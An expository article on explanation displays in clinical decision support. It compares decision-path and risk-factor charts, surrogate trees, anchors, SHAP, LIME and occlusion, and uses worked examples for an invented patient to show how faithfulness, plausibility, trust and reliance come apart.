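# Decision-path and risk-factor displays for clinicians: what they show of the model and what they do to trust

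## Two kinds of display and the claim made for them

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient, such as the chance that a wound will become infected or advice to admit someone to hospital. Many CDS tools also show reasons for their output, often in one of two forms. A decision-path display diagrams a sequence of yes/no tests that supposedly led to the prediction. A risk-factor display charts or lists the patient features that raised or lowered the predicted risk, usually with the size of each feature's effect. Developers and researchers often claim that such displays make clinicians trust the tool. A display could do this even when the tool is untrustworthy, so we need to know both whether the display raises trust and whether that added trust is justified.

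### What a prediction model takes in and puts out

A clinical prediction model takes facts about one patient and returns a probability. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) work through a typical case using a public heart disease dataset of 1,189 records from five hospital systems. Each record states whether the patient had coronary artery disease and lists 11 features, including age, sex, type of chest pain, serum cholesterol and highest heart rate reached. A learning algorithm fits a model to these records, and the model then turns a new patient's 11 features into a probability of disease. To turn that probability into a recommendation, someone picks a threshold, and the software prints "admit" or "refer" for every patient above it.

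Some models are simple enough to work through by hand. A logistic regression is a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability. A single decision tree is a flow chart. The primer's example is a random forest, which grows many decision trees on different samples of the records and averages their outputs. A reader can follow any one of those trees, but no single sequence of tests produces the average of several hundred, so nobody can read the forest's output in the same way. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, attribute this opacity partly to such models' capacity to handle dozens or hundreds of factors at once, which is also what makes them strong.

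### One invented patient, two explanations

In this invented example, a 74-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. Her C-reactive protein (CRP, a blood marker of inflammation) is 90 mg/L, well above normal, and her oxygen saturation is 92%, which is somewhat low. The hospital's model uses 40 features and estimates her risk of serious deterioration within a week at 46%. It recommends admission for anyone above 30%, including her.

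A decision-path display would explain the advice as a short flow chart. For example, it might show that the patient's CRP was above 50 mg/L, then that oxygen saturation was below 94%, then that the patient was over 70, which led to the advice to admit. Because the chart shows the order of the tests and their cut-offs, the doctor can see that a saturation of 95% would have led to a different branch. The chart doesn't show how much each test mattered.

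A risk-factor display would start from the average patient's risk, say 20%, and list what moved this patient away from it: CRP +12 points, oxygen saturation +9, age +6, no previous admissions −2, the other 36 features together +1. These add up to 26 points, raising the risk from 20% to 46%. The display shows the doctor the size of each contribution, but no order or cut-offs. The points are often SHAP values. A feature's SHAP value is its effect on the risk, in points, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added.

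As Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, a purely predictive model learns associations, and an explanation of it describes how the model uses the features. Neither display shows causes, so "CRP +12" does not mean that lowering the CRP would take 12 points off the patient's risk.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

A doctor cannot tell how either picture relates to the model just by looking at it. If the hospital's model is a single decision tree, the software ran exactly the three tests shown in the path. A random forest has no such path, so the developer must have made the picture some other way, such as by fitting a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex model's outputs, and showing the surrogate's path. Similarly, the points in a risk-factor chart may be the actual terms of an additive score or credits that someone worked out later for a forest. An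 explanation computed afterward for a model that people cannot read directly is called a post hoc explanation.

Cinà and colleagues, who defend explainable AI in medicine, still advise using a simple, readable model whenever possible. They deny that this always reduces accuracy, and cite a readable stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Their example is attention, the weights inside a language model that researchers had read as showing which words mattered, until later work cast doubt on that reading. A decision tree with three tests leaves little to verify, so the warning matters more for larger models that are also called inherently interpretable.

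Surrogates are scored by fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. With a fidelity of 95%, the invented patient may still be among the 5% for whom the outputs differ. Even where the outputs agree, the surrogate may have reached "admit" by tests that played no part in the forest's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that inferring matching reasons from matching outputs assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is hard to believe in general.

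### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reports what actually determined the model's output. Plausibility is how far it agrees with what a clinician already believes about the case. (Definitions of plausibility vary. Jacovi and Goldberg mean how convincing an explanation is to people, while *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) means its fit with the user's understanding of the model. A doctor on a shift mostly has the patient to compare it with.)

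Suppose the invented patient's 46% came mainly from another feature, her arrival by ambulance, because ambulance patients in the training records had fared badly. The chart with CRP at the top would then be unfaithful. It would still be plausible, because a raised CRP, low oxygen and old age are what a doctor would worry about. A chart with "arrived by ambulance" at the top would be faithful but look odd.

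A display that looks odd can be valuable. Padmanabhan and colleagues recount a well-known case in which a risk model had learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. The records reflected the aggressive care that these patients usually receive, which the model did not take into account. A faithful display would have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, giving a doctor good reason to object.

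Cinà and colleagues defend explaining individual predictions in roughly this way. They argue that a highlighted patch of an X-ray has no fixed meaning but "glucose" in a health record does, so a clinician can consider whether the reasons are sensible. This defence works only if the display is faithful to the model. A clinician who checks reasons against medical knowledge is testing plausibility, and will catch a bad reason if the display reports it correctly, but not if the display replaces it with a plausible one. Cinà and colleagues concede that confirmation bias makes this worse, because people more readily believe explanations that match their own views. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when decisions have serious consequences. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) applies the same worry to medicine, where the result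 may be misplaced confidence. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem in itself, because the user wants to understand the decision process and did not ask to be persuaded.

### Trust, confidence and reliance

Trust is a clinician's stated willingness to depend on the tool, confidence is how sure clinicians are of their own decisions, and reliance is how far a decision moves toward the tool's advice. Suppose the doctor had meant to send the invented patient home with antibiotics, but the tool advises admission. After seeing the display, she shows trust by rating the tool 6 out of 7 for dependability. Her confidence rises if she was 60% sure of her original plan and is 80% sure of her final decision. If she changes her plan and admits the patient, she has relied on the tool. Researchers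 measure trust mostly by questionnaire and reliance by comparing decisions with advice.

Any one of the three can change without the others. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information from chatbots, draws on Lee and See's earlier distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and cites experiments in which task difficulty and uncertainty changed reliance but not trust. A doctor with a full waiting room may follow a tool she rates poorly, while another may rate it highly and never change a decision because of it.

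Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so more reliance is good only when the advice is right. If the invented patient would have recovered safely at home, the doctor who overruled the tool's advice to admit her relied on it appropriately, and the doctor who followed that advice did not.

"Confidence" can be confusing because it may refer to the doctor or the model. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, note that modellers call a predicted probability the model's confidence. That probability has no fixed relation to how sure the doctor feels.

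Kelly and colleagues also separate intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that the model's reasoning fits one's expectations, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence of how well the model performs. Displays affect intrinsic trust. The researchers interviewed psychologists at a Danish online psychiatry clinic while they tried a treatment-prediction model on synthetic patient records. Seeing the features for and against each prediction helped to build trust because they mirrored clinical reasoning. Interviews can establish that the psychologists found the display plausible, but not that the model reasoned that way. The psychologists trusted the model only for low-risk uses, such as screening before an interview, and wanted continuing evaluation data to sustain that trust.

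### Why regulators ask for reasons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance, describes the decision support that does not count as one. Under the current version, issued on 29 January, such software must, among other things, let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. One of FDA's examples, a tool that lists follow-up options after a mammogram, fails partly because clinicians get no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A risk-factor display is an obvious remedy, but FDA's recommendations on this point include no test of whether the displayed variables are the ones that influenced the model's output. A tool for urgent decisions would not meet the requirement even with a display, since FDA considers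 clinicians unlikely to have time for the review. The invented patient's admission tool might well be a device whatever it displayed.

### The claim as a chain

Papers differ in how strongly they claim that explanations improve trust. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) calls explainability a recognised key factor in improving trust and reliance. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) report the more cautious proposal that explanations could increase clinicians' appropriate trust and thereby adoption. Kelly and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that explanations raised trust when they were clear and clinically relevant, but had no effect or lowered it when they were confusing or poorly matched to the task.

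For a display to help patients by way of trust, five things have to hold, and each can fail while the others stand.

| Link | How it could fail for the invented patient | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The display reports the model | CRP tops the chart, but the ambulance drove the 46% | Computation on the model: a surrogate's fidelity, or the change in output after someone removes the top-ranked features |
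| The clinician understands the display | The doctor reads "CRP +12" as the benefit of treating the inflammation | Comprehension questions; asking clinicians to predict the model's output from the display |
| Trust changes | The doctor understands the chart and learns nothing new from it | Questionnaires and interviews |
| Reliance changes | The doctor rates the tool higher and still sends the patient home | Decisions before and after the advice, or with and without the display |
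| Decisions improve | The doctor follows the tool more often, including when it is wrong | Decisions scored against a known right answer, with some wrong advice among the cases |

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful, that is, without accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, yet the highlights are unfaithful by design. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would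 already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

The last step in the chain can also fail even when the earlier ones succeed. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites studies in which explanations increased reliance without making people better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of how often clinicians took the advice would reveal this.

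Many papers on medical explanations do not test them with users. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched specifically for evaluations with people, yet 84 of the 274 healthcare papers they examined at the last stage of screening contained none. According to their review, most researchers who do evaluate explanations measure understanding, trust and performance, a list that does not include reliance.

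## How decision-path displays are made and where they depart from the model

A decision path may come directly from the model. Otherwise, a developer has to pick one from hundreds of paths, fit a second model to obtain one, or draw one by hand. The resulting diagrams show very different amounts of the model's calculation.

### A single tree

Suppose the hospital replaced its 40-feature model with one small decision tree. The tree first tests whether CRP is above 50 mg/L. Both branches then test oxygen saturation and admit anyone below 94%. Among patients at 94% or above, the high-CRP branch admits those over 70, and everyone else goes home.

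The invented patient (CRP 90, saturation 92%, age 74) has a CRP above 50 and then a saturation below 94%, so the software advises admission. The path records exactly what the software ran, but it misleads a doctor who reads it as a list of reasons, because the CRP result made no difference. If her CRP had been 5, the software would have followed the other branch, applied the same saturation test and given the same advice.

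Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, define the problem exactly. A set of conditions S explains the output of a model f for a patient v if

$$\text{for every possible patient } x:\quad x \text{ meets every condition in } S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(v)$$

and if dropping any one condition would break that guarantee. A path is redundant when it contains more than such a minimal set. To find out whether a test is needed, take it off the path and look at every path that ends in the opposite advice. If each of those still conflicts with one of the remaining tests, the removed test was unnecessary. In the constructed tree two paths end in "send home", and both require a saturation of at least 94%. The patient's 92% rules out both, whatever her CRP.

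The same check on all five paths gives this:

| Tests on the path | Advice | Tests that guarantee the advice |
|---|---|---|
| CRP above 50, saturation below 94% | Admit | Saturation |
| CRP above 50, saturation 94% or more, over 70 | Admit | CRP and age |
| CRP above 50, saturation 94% or more, 70 or under | Send home | Saturation and age |
| CRP 50 or below, saturation below 94% | Admit | Saturation |
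| CRP 50 or below, saturation 94% or more | Send home | CRP and saturation |

Only the last path has no test to spare.

The patient's path also omits a second reason for admission, which would be sufficient on its own. Suppose the doctor distrusts the oxygen reading, repeats it and gets 95%. The path makes it look as if this could change the advice, but the tree would still recommend admission because the patient is over 70 with a high CRP. The display shows only the reason that the software happened to reach first. The tree would recommend sending her home only if her saturation were normal and either her CRP or her age were lower.

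Moving the saturation test to the top would shorten her path to a single test, but other paths would still include unnecessary tests. For someone over 70 with a high CRP and normal saturation, the path would still include saturation, although age and CRP alone guarantee admission. Izza and colleagues prove that the number of unnecessary tests on a path can grow without limit, even in a tree where removing any node would reduce accuracy. In clinical terms, their example is a rule that admits patients who have either a high CRP and old age, or low saturation and fast breathing. A tree for this rule might test CRP and age first. A younger patient with a high CRP, low saturation and fast breathing then gets a path with all four results on it, although the last two are enough for admission. Adding more pairs to the rule can lengthen the path indefinitely, while two conditions remain enough to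 explain the advice.

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) grew trees on 67 public datasets with two learning programs. On average, 32.1% of paths from one program and 46.9% from the other were redundant, meaning that they included tests not needed to guarantee the answer. The lower figure came from a commercial product sold for its interpretability, which the researchers had limited to six levels of tests. Redundancy was worse in deeper trees. On a thyroid dataset, one path had 40 tests when five or six features were enough to guarantee the answer.

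They also checked trees that other people had published. One came from MediBoost, which its developers presented as an interpretable tool for sorting patients into groups. Of that tree's 20 paths, 65% were redundant, and about a third of the features on those paths were unnecessary. One path contained contradictory tests, so no patient could follow it.

The researchers' algorithms identified unnecessary tests in well under a second per tree on average, so a developer could drop these tests from a display or print them in grey. Whether to drop them depends on what else the display shows. Izza and colleagues equate interpretability with short explanations of the final category, here "admit" or "send home". If the tool also prints a risk, the CRP test might separate low-saturation patients at 60% from those at 35%. Both groups are above the 30% threshold for admission, so the CRP result would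 change the printed risk without changing the advice.

### One path out of hundreds

A random forest has a genuine decision path to draw for each tree. Suppose the hospital's forest has 500 trees, each tree votes on whether the patient will deteriorate, and the 46% risk means that 230 of them voted yes. If a developer displays a path from one of those 230 trees, the picture will support admission, even though a path from any of the other 270 would count against it. Either path would accurately show one tree's calculation, but that calculation accounts for only one of the 500 votes.

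Boosted trees make a single path even harder to interpret. A boosting program adds trees one at a time and fits each to the errors left by the earlier trees. Each path ends in a small contribution to the prediction rather than the prediction itself. The software adds up the contributions from all the trees, usually in log-odds, and converts the total into a probability. In log-odds, the invented patient's rise from 20% to 46% is a move from −1.39 to −0.16, or 1.23. If the displayed tree contributed 0.10, its path accounts for about 8% of the rise. The other trees may have moved her risk in either direction, using features that the display doesn't show.

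Wang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of prostate cancer aggressiveness through the combined analysis of prostate MRI*, present a decision-path display for a model that predicts from scans whether a prostate cancer is aggressive. They built the model with LightGBM, a boosting program, using data from 335 patients at one hospital. They write that tracing a patient's path through the model gives clinicians intuitive decision support and helps build trust in the predictions.

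The researchers did not test the path display with clinicians. Radiologists outlined the tumours and pathologists graded the tissue, but nobody rated the display or made decisions with and without it. The results section describes what such a display makes possible and shows an example. The researchers did check heatmaps of the scans against pathology reports for 20 patients and found a match in 19, but this tested where an image-recognition network responded to the scan, not how the trees used its output.

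The display also shows only part of the calculation behind the final prediction. Wang and colleagues do not report how many trees their model contains (LightGBM builds 100 by default). The model they drew uses 26 features, selected from 1,834 measurements of tumour shape, brightness and texture and 6,144 outputs of the image network. A test on one of those network outputs has a cut-off but no clinical name, so a doctor has nothing at the bedside to compare it with. The researchers say the biological significance of such features is hard to interpret. They recommend using a nomogram, a scoring chart that combines this model's score with age, tumour length, the radiologist's rating of the scan and the blood level of prostate-specific antigen. The drawn path ends before those four enter the calculation.

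Some methods summarise a forest better than drawing an arbitrary tree does. *BELLATREX* (2022) proposes extracting a few paths from a trained forest for each patient, chosen so that their combined prediction stays close to the forest's. The doctor then sees rules that the forest contains and that were selected to be representative. These rules still leave out whatever the other trees tested.

### A tree fitted around one patient

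When the model contains no trees, or too many to display, a developer can fit a surrogate tree. A local surrogate only has to match the model for patients similar to the doctor's current patient, so a small tree can stand in for a complicated model.

AraucanaXAI is a program that does this. Its developers, Parimbelli, Buonocore and colleagues (2023), in *Why did AI get this one wrong?*, evaluated it in situations where explanations matter most, including disagreement between model and physician and predictions that rest on scarce data. For the invented patient, the program would work roughly as follows:

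1. It searches the training records for the patients most similar to her, say 60 of them.
2. It generates artificial patients who resemble these neighbours, for example by interpolating between two real ones, until there are 100 in all.
3. It runs the hospital's model on all 100 and records the advice for each. What actually happened to the real patients plays no part.
4. It fits a decision tree that predicts the recorded advice from the patients' features.
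5. It runs the invented patient through this new tree and displays the tests she meets.

The program does not use the internal workings of the hospital's model, so it works equally well on a forest or a neural network. For the same reason, the tests in the picture all come from the new tree. The package's example code, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, limits the tree to a depth of three, so no path could contain more than three tests, even if the model used all 40 features. A deeper tree may match the model more often, but it gives the doctor more to read and can include the redundant tests that Izza and colleagues found.

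If $f$ is the model, $g$ the surrogate and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the neighbours, the surrogate's fidelity is

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[g(z_j)=f(z_j)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ. If the new tree gives the model's advice for 92 of the 100 neighbours, its fidelity is 92%.

Suppose the invented patient is among the other eight. The hospital's model outputs "admit", but her path through the surrogate ends in "send home", so the display would explain a recommendation that the model did not make. The software can easily detect this by comparing the two outputs before it shows anything, and it could then withhold the path or fit another tree. If a developer instead prints the path with the model's "admit" at the end, the doctor sees a set of tests that led to "send home" in the surrogate.

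A figure of 92% may also be less impressive than it sounds. Patients who resemble each other tend to get the same advice, so the model might recommend admission for 90 of the 100 neighbours. A surrogate with no tests, which predicts "admit" every time, would then score 90%, only two cases fewer than the fitted tree.

The choice of neighbours affects the score as well. LIME, a widely used method that usually fits a weighted sum instead of a tree, handles this with weights. As *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* (2026) sets out, it looks for the surrogate that minimises

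$$L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the mismatch between surrogate and model around the patient $x$, $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity and $D$ is the distance between two patients. A neighbour at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02, so errors close to the patient count far more than distant ones. Someone has to choose $\sigma$ and decide how many years of age count as equal to one point of oxygen saturation. Different choices can produce a different tree for the same patient, and so can a second run with the same settings if the program generates its artificial patients at random.

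*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) tested AraucanaXAI on a boosted model that predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed hospital or home care. Clinicians later rated the explanations. AraucanaXAI fits a new surrogate tree for each patient, and the trees agreed with the model for 48 of 50 patients (96%) and gave the opposite answer for the other two. This figure measures something different from the 92% above. It counts whether each tree matched the model for its own patient, which is only weak evidence of how well the tree matched for that patient's neighbours.

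In the same study, SHAP explanations scored 50 out of 50. SHAP values add up to the model's output by construction, so this score was guaranteed and should not count as evidence that SHAP describes the model's reasoning better.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be wrong about the patient. *Differential Diagnosis of Parotid Tumors on Ultrasound* (2026) tests surrogate trees that, unusually, imitate human examiners instead of a model. It scores each tree against the examiner's own labels to measure fidelity, and against the tissue diagnosis to measure clinical performance. A perfect imitation of a poor examiner would score 100% on fidelity and badly on clinical performance. Likewise, when a hospital model is wrong, a surrogate with high fidelity will usually be wrong too, and will show clinicians a tidy path to the wrong answer.

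Parimbelli and colleagues claim superior fidelity for their surrogate tree. *LIMEtree* (2020), which describes a surrogate tree that explains several possible outcomes at once, claims full fidelity in certain cases and calls the resulting explanations trustworthy. Full fidelity would remove the eight disagreements from the example, but it would not show that the tree and the model reach their outputs for the same reasons. If all the neighbours who came by ambulance also had low saturation, a tree that tests only saturation could match the model's output for all of them even if the model relied on ambulance arrival.

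### Rules with a stated precision

An anchor is a single if-then rule that a program finds for one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in 2018. For the invented patient the rule might be "if saturation is below 94% and CRP is above 50, the model advises admission", with a precision of 97%. To build it, the program starts with an empty rule and adds conditions that are true of the patient. After each addition it generates many artificial patients who meet the conditions and runs the model on them. Precision is the share for whom the model gives the same advice as it gave the patient:

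$$\text{precision}(A)=P\left(f(z)=f(x)\mid z \text{ meets every condition in } A\right)$$

The search stops once the estimated precision passes a chosen level, such as 95%. Coverage is the share of all patients to whom the rule applies. A rule with 30 conditions might be very precise but apply to almost no other patients.

An anchor cannot contradict the tool's advice for the patient it explains, because the program starts from that advice. The rule fails for the remaining 3%, who are artificial patients with low saturation and a high CRP whom the model would send home. At least one of the other 38 features must change the model's advice for them, but the rule doesn't identify that feature or show whether it also mattered for the invented patient being explained.

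The 97% also depends on which artificial patients the program generates. If it varies each feature independently, many will be people who could hardly exist, such as a 25-year-old with dementia and six previous admissions for heart failure. The model's advice for these patients counts toward precision as much as its advice for ordinary ones.

Izza and colleagues require an explanation to hold for every possible patient, which amounts to a precision of exactly 100%, and they warn that anchors, LIME and SHAP offer no such guarantee. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) shows how to check local explanations against an entire boosted tree model. The method adds the conditions that the guarantee needs to explanations that are too optimistic, and removes unnecessary ones from explanations that are too pessimistic. The guaranteed explanations can be longer than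 the originals. For a busy doctor, an explanation with two conditions and 97% precision may be more useful than one with nine conditions and 100% precision, provided the display shows the 97% and explains which patients it describes.

### Diagrams that only look like paths

The SHAP decision plot has a misleading name, because it contains no tests, cut-offs or branches. It shows a line that starts at the average patient's risk, moves sideways by one feature's contribution at each step, and ends at the model's prediction. The order of the steps is a layout choice. The contributions are SHAP values, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) show how to compute for entire forests and boosted models in *Explainable AI for Trees*. Unlike a single drawn path, the plot therefore reflects every tree in the model.

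The order in which a plot adds the features can change which finding seems to tip the decision. With the contributions from the invented patient's risk-factor chart, a plot that begins with the smallest effects rises from 20% to 21% for the 36 minor features, falls to 19% for no previous admissions, then rises to 25% for age, 34% for saturation and 46% for CRP. It crosses the 30% admission threshold at saturation. A plot that begins with the largest effect reaches 32% at the first step, so CRP seems to have tipped the decision. Both plots use the same contributions and end at 46%. A doctor who reads either as a sequence will conclude that a particular finding triggered the advice, but the model's calculation has no step at which that happens.

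A running total leaves much unexplained even when a clinician reads it correctly. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) discusses a mortality score of 4 that the same SHAP method for trees divides into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2. The survey argues against calling this a "white box" explanation, because a user who sees only the four numbers cannot tell why they are right, what they mean medically or why adding them makes sense.

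Flowcharts written by a person or a language model can be even further from the model's computation. A designer might draw the hospital's existing admission guideline as a flowchart and place it beside the model's score. A developer might send the patient's record and the word "admit" to a language model and ask for the reasoning as a flowchart. The language model then has the patient's data and the decision, but no information about how the hospital's model got from one to the other. It can still write a plausible path through CRP, oxygen saturation and age, even if arrival by ambulance drove the prediction.

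*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) describes a growing use of language models to explain other models. A language model can write a flowchart without ever running the hospital's model, whereas surrogates and anchors require running it on many patients.

A developer can still test such a flowchart if it has definite cut-offs, by running it on 1,000 past patients and counting how often its advice matches the model's, as with a surrogate tree. If the flowchart has steps like "inflammation significant?", the developer can't calculate its fidelity until someone defines "significant". If the hospital lets the flowchart itself determine the advice, the flowchart becomes the model, and its paths are as faithful as those of any single tree.

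## How risk-factor displays are made and where they depart from the model

When the points in a risk-factor chart are not the model's own terms, they depend on choices that rarely appear on the screen.

### Points scores and regression coefficients

A bar chart can show a points score in full, because the score is just the sum of the points for each risk factor. If a hospital's score gives 2 points for a CRP above 50 mg/L, 3 for an oxygen saturation below 94% and 1 for age over 70, a patient who meets all three criteria scores 6, and the chart shows bars of 2, 3 and 1.

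A logistic regression also adds up terms, but it does so in log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds}=b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_px_p$$

Here $x_j$ is the patient's value for a feature and $b_j$ is that feature's coefficient. To show how she differs from the average patient, a developer can draw a bar of length $b_j(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$ for each feature, where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average value. Suppose the CRP coefficient is 0.01 per mg/L and the average CRP is 30 mg/L. Her CRP of 90 mg/L then contributes exactly 0.6 more than the average CRP would, on the model's scale.

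Few doctors think in log-odds, but the bars are no longer exact when a developer converts them to percentage points of risk. Adding 0.6 to the log-odds raises one patient's risk from 5% to 9%, another's from 20% to 31% and a third's from 50% to 65%. The same CRP result therefore adds 4, 11 or 15 percentage points, depending on the patient's other findings. Even when the model is simple, a chart in percentage points needs a rule for dividing them among the findings.

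Coefficients are also harder to interpret when features are correlated, as Mumuni and Mumuni explain. If CRP and a second inflammation marker nearly always rise together, a model that puts all the weight on CRP will predict almost the same risks as one that splits the weight between them. Each chart would accurately show its own model, but the first would have no bar for the second marker, so a missing bar doesn't mean that a marker is useless for prediction.

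### SHAP

SHAP is a rule for sharing out the points. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from a formula that game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. The features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

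$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group of features whose values are known, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction given only those values. The bracket is the change in that average when the value of feature $i$ is also known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Take a small model with two features. The average risk is 20%. It becomes 30% if the software knows only that CRP is high, 40% if it knows only that saturation is low, and 70% if it knows both. Two features can arrive in two orders:

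| Order | Points for CRP | Points for saturation |
|---|---|---|
| CRP first | 10 (20% to 30%) | 40 (30% to 70%) |
| Saturation first | 30 (40% to 70%) | 20 (20% to 40%) |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The CRP finding alone adds 10 points and the saturation finding alone adds 20, but together they add 50. SHAP splits the extra 20 points equally between them, so the bars show 20 points for CRP and 30 for saturation. The bars don't show that 20 of the 50 points arise only when both findings are present.

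A model without any interaction could produce the same chart. Suppose high CRP alone gave 40%, low saturation alone gave 50%, and both gave 70%. The bars would again be 20 and 30. If the doctor then found that the oxygen probe was faulty, so the saturation was unknown, the risk would fall to 30% in the first model and 40% in the second. Only the second figure is above the hospital's admission threshold, so the doctor would get opposite advice from the two models even though their charts were identical.

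In a more extreme case from *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), a model multiplies together independent features that each average zero. SHAP then gives every feature an equal share of the output, even if one value is far larger than the rest.

Exact SHAP values also take a lot of computing. A model with 40 features has about a trillion possible groups $S$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model. Programs for tree models use the structure of the trees to reduce the computation. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for any model, estimates the values from a sample of the groups.

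### LIME and occlusion

LIME, the local surrogate method from the previous section, can also produce a risk-factor chart by displaying the largest weights in its weighted sum. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with a picture of a flu patient in which sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

In a simplified LIME for the first two-feature model, the program fits the sum to only four versions of the patient: both findings (70%), CRP only (30%), saturation only (40%) and neither (20%). If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 15% and adds 20 points for CRP and 30 for saturation. The total is 65%, five points below the model's prediction. If the program narrows the neighbourhood for the same model and patient, giving the four versions weights of 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.02, the sum starts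 at 2% and adds about 29 points for CRP and 39 for saturation.

Lundberg and Lee found a set of weights that makes this kind of regression return SHAP values exactly. They object that LIME's usual weights are chosen by rule of thumb and may produce bars that don't add up to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the patient, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest estimating how well the sum fits and showing that estimate to the user.

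Occlusion removes one feature and measures how far the prediction falls. In the example, removing CRP lowers the predicted risk from 70% to 40%, so CRP gets 30 points. Removing saturation instead lowers it to 30%, so saturation gets 40 points.

| Method | CRP | Saturation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each finding on its own | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| SHAP | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | 29 | 39 | 68 |
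| Occlusion | 30 | 40 | 70 |

Occlusion counts the shared 20 points twice, so its total exceeds the actual rise of 50. It can also miss a feature altogether. Suppose either finding alone were enough to raise the risk from 20% to 70%, and having both raised it no further. Removing one would change nothing, so occlusion would score both at zero, while SHAP would give each 25 points.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 explanation methods differ in three choices: how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the effects. If a display prints "CRP +20" without stating those choices, the doctor has to guess what the 20 points mean, even when the arithmetic is correct.

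### The comparison patient and overlapping features

Every SHAP bar depends on a comparison group. In the logistic regression above, the CRP bar was 0.6 because the average CRP was 30. If the developer compared the patient only with other feverish patients, whose average might be 80, the bar would shrink to 0.1, though her predicted risk would stay the same. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the "average" patient may not resemble a typical clinical case, and Kumar and colleagues add that there may be no possible patient whose risk equals the average. The bars also don't show a doctor why this patient scored higher than the last person with pneumonia, because they compare her with a group average.

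When features are correlated, it is unclear how the software should treat one as unknown. One approach, which Kumar and colleagues call conditional, averages over patients who resemble this one in the features already known. This can spread credit to features that add no information. Suppose a database stores CRP twice, once in mg/L and once in mg/dL, and the model from the first SHAP example receives both columns but makes the same predictions. Kumar and colleagues' formulas for a duplicated feature now give saturation 33 points and each CRP column 8, compared with 20 for the original single CRP column. Even together, the two columns get only 17.

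The other approach, which they call interventional, fills in the unknown features with values from other patients, ignoring how the features are related. It assigns zero to any feature the model never uses. But, like the sampling for anchors, it can create impossible patients, for example by combining one patient's height and weight with another's body mass index. The model's predictions for these patients may be arbitrary, yet they still affect the bars. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a catch-22. They classify KernelSHAP as interventional and the original program for trees as conditional, so two charts labelled "SHAP" may rest on different definitions.

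### Reruns and ages in bands

KernelSHAP and LIME both sample at random, so running either one twice on the same patient can give different bars. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned LIME users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. Patel (2026) measured it in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* and used it as a baseline for judging the effect of a routine database choice, whether to store age in years or in bands.

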